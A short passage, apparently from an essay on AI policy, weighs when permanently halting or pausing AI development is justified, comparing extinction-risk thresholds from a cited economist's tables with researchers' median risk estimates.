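Supporters of PauseAI's position, which accepts that AI development might never be safe enough to resume, need stronger assumptions. In the middle row of Jones's first table, which assumes that AI would bring fast growth and halve the death rate, never using AI is the better choice only if the risk of extinction is above 29 percent. If narrower tools could lengthen lives as much, as many signatories of the Superintelligence Statement expect, that threshold falls to roughly 5 percent. The median researcher's estimate of the risk is also about 5 percent, so for people who accept it, the case for a permanent ban depends largely on whether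 narrower tools can deliver those longer lives.

Opposing any pause also requires believing either that the risk is very small or that waiting would hardly reduce it. We cannot tell from the models whether either belief is right, because none estimates how much safer a year of research would make AI.
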